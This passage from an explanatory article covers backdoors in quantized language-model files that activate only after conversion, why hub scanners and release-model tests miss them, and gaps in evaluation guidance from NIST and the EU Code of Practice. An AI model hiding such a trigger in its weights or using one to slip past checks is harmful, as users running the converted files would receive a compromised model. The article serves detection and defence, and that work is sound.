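Ollama's library carried no warning about the broken files and did not state the quantization method. Patodiya recommends that registries test each low-bit file on 15 short programming tasks before publishing it. The test takes about 30 seconds of generation on a consumer graphics card. It would catch broken files but not most backdoors, since many attacked models still program well. A registry that already runs each file could also send it a few hundred ordinary and harmful requests with modest extra compute. This would expose many of the attacks that need no trigger.

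Hugging Face scans uploads, and *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes it as the only major hub with built-in scanners. According to Fogel and colleagues, the scanners check for known malware, unsafe code that runs when a program loads the file, and other vulnerabilities in the file itself. These checks protect the user's computer, but they don't test how the model behaves. A quantization-conditioned backdoor consists of ordinary-looking numbers, so such scanners can't detect it.

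In its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". For a result to apply to a deployed model, an evaluation report would need to name the exact file, its format and calibration data, and the software and hardware that ran it.

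The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to publish summaries of their safety work when this is needed to reduce risks. It exempts models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Kadadekar's results are a good reason to test a quantized version before assuming it is as safe as the original.

Researchers built the transformation-triggered backdoors described so far as demonstrations. It is not known whether an attacker has planted one on a public hub. A lack of reports would not rule it out, because the hubs' scanners and tests of the released models would probably miss such a backdoor. To search for one, someone would have to convert popular models in the usual ways and compare their behavior before and after. Patodiya's survey of 305 files shows that one person can run quantized models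 on that scale, but Patodiya checked only for files that fail at programming.
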